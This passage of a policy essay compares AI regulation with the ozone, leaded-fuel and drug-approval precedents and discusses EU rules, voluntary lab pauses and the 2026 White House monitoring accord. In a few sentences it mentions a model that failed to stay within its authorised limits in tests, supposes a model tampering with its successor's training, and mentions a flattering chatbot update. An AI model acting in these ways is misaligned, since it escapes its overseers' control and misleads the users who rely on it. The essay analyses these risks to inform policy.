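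Vykhrest, who has worked on safety at TikTok, wants companies to assess risks before they build a product. She also warns against laws written in a crisis, such as Germany's law on illegal online speech, which she considers too blunt. Her warning matters because many early alarms prove false.

The EU has postponed some of its early AI rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 in fields such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2028 for products such as medical devices. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to release systems early and avoid changing their design significantly afterwards, which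 makes later correction harder.

Early action is well justified when it is cheap and easy to reverse, as incident reporting and outside testing are. An early ban is harder to justify unless the possible damage is very large or permanent.

### Substitutes make limits affordable

DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, and refiners could prevent engine knock without lead. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists the lack of substitutes as one of eight reasons why AI should be harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That reason fits the most capable general models, since customers want them for things that nothing else can do.

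A rule can limit one feature or use of an AI model without requiring the company to replace the whole model. A company can train a less flattering chatbot, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or charge subscriptions instead of selling advertisements. Specialised systems can also do some of the work of general-purpose models. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot hold a conversation or break into a computer. Such tools still need checks, because someone might use them to design a dangerous germ.

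The EU's newest ban follows this approach. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Ordinary image generators remain legal, so the ban has little effect on legitimate users.

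Substitutes may also appear once a limit looks likely, as they did for CFCs. AI companies would have more reason to develop chatbots that flatter less but are still popular if every competitor also had to reduce flattery. The ozone precedent is therefore useful for particular features of AI, but it gives little reason to expect an inexpensive limit on general capability.

### Competitors need shared rules

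Overfishing and Meta's conditional settlement with the American states both show why companies are reluctant to hold back alone.

AI companies held back voluntarily several times in 2026, although Dasdan had written in December 2025 that voluntary pauses were not happening. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for release in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

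These decisions show that companies sometimes accept delays without a legal order. But the decisions followed visible failures, and each company decided for itself when to resume, so they are weak evidence that any company would hold back for years while its rivals advanced.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it and does not name the auditors. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board committee meetings by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration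 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Voluntary coordination is also legally risky. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, but competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A statute would reduce this risk, since companies that obey the same law do not need a separate agreement. Congress is considering such a statute, the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management and outside evaluation.

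Shared rules also have to be visible to everyone they affect. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the US government has kept its rulebook for the most advanced models private, which has annoyed smaller developers.

Rivalry between states is the biggest obstacle to governing advanced AI. The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and the EU can similarly deny American or Chinese developers access to its market. That threat is strong for a company with European customers, but it gives the EU little influence over an army developing its own weapons, and the EU's AI law does not cover military systems.

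Dasdan cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about such weapons. But countries already at war are an extreme case, and the United States and the Soviet Union did agree to limit nuclear missiles. Dasdan's ranking of AI as far harder to control than climate change also depends on his own judgment of how to score each difficulty.

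The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. AI needs shared rules as much as fishing does, but no binding agreement yet covers the main competing states.

### Irreversible damage deserves stricter limits

Rules that take effect only after damage is visible are poorly suited to lasting harms. CFC-12 stays in the air for about a century, and children do not regain the IQ points they lose to lead. Drug approval is a better model. *Regulation Works*, a blog essay from June 2026, describes how Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide around 1960 because the maker's safety data did not satisfy her. In countries that had approved it, at least 10,000 children were born with severe defects. The essay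 is a collection of regulatory successes, so it shows that strict rules can work but not how often they do.

Much of the damage AI could do is reversible. OpenAI could withdraw the update that made its model flatter users, although it could not undo anything a user had done on the model's advice. But if a developer lets users download a model, users can keep their copies even after a regulator orders it off the market. The EU's power to restrict a model is therefore most useful before release.

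Even a check just before release may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model used inside a company could also tamper with its successor's training before either is released. Limits on such risks therefore have to cover training and internal use as well as release.

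The evidence for the worst outcomes from AI is weaker than it was for ozone damage from CFCs. Molina and Rowland could describe the reactions that would destroy ozone. Nobody has a comparably tested account of how an AI system would cause a permanent catastrophe, or a sound estimate of how likely it is. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance when patients die before a useful medicine arrives.

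These uncertainties are a reason not to require approval before release for every chatbot, as is done for new drugs. Such approval is easier to justify for downloadable models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Strict limits are also easier to justify for agents that can reach external computers during training. A chatbot's tone needs less advance control, as long as the company monitors its effects and can change it quickly.
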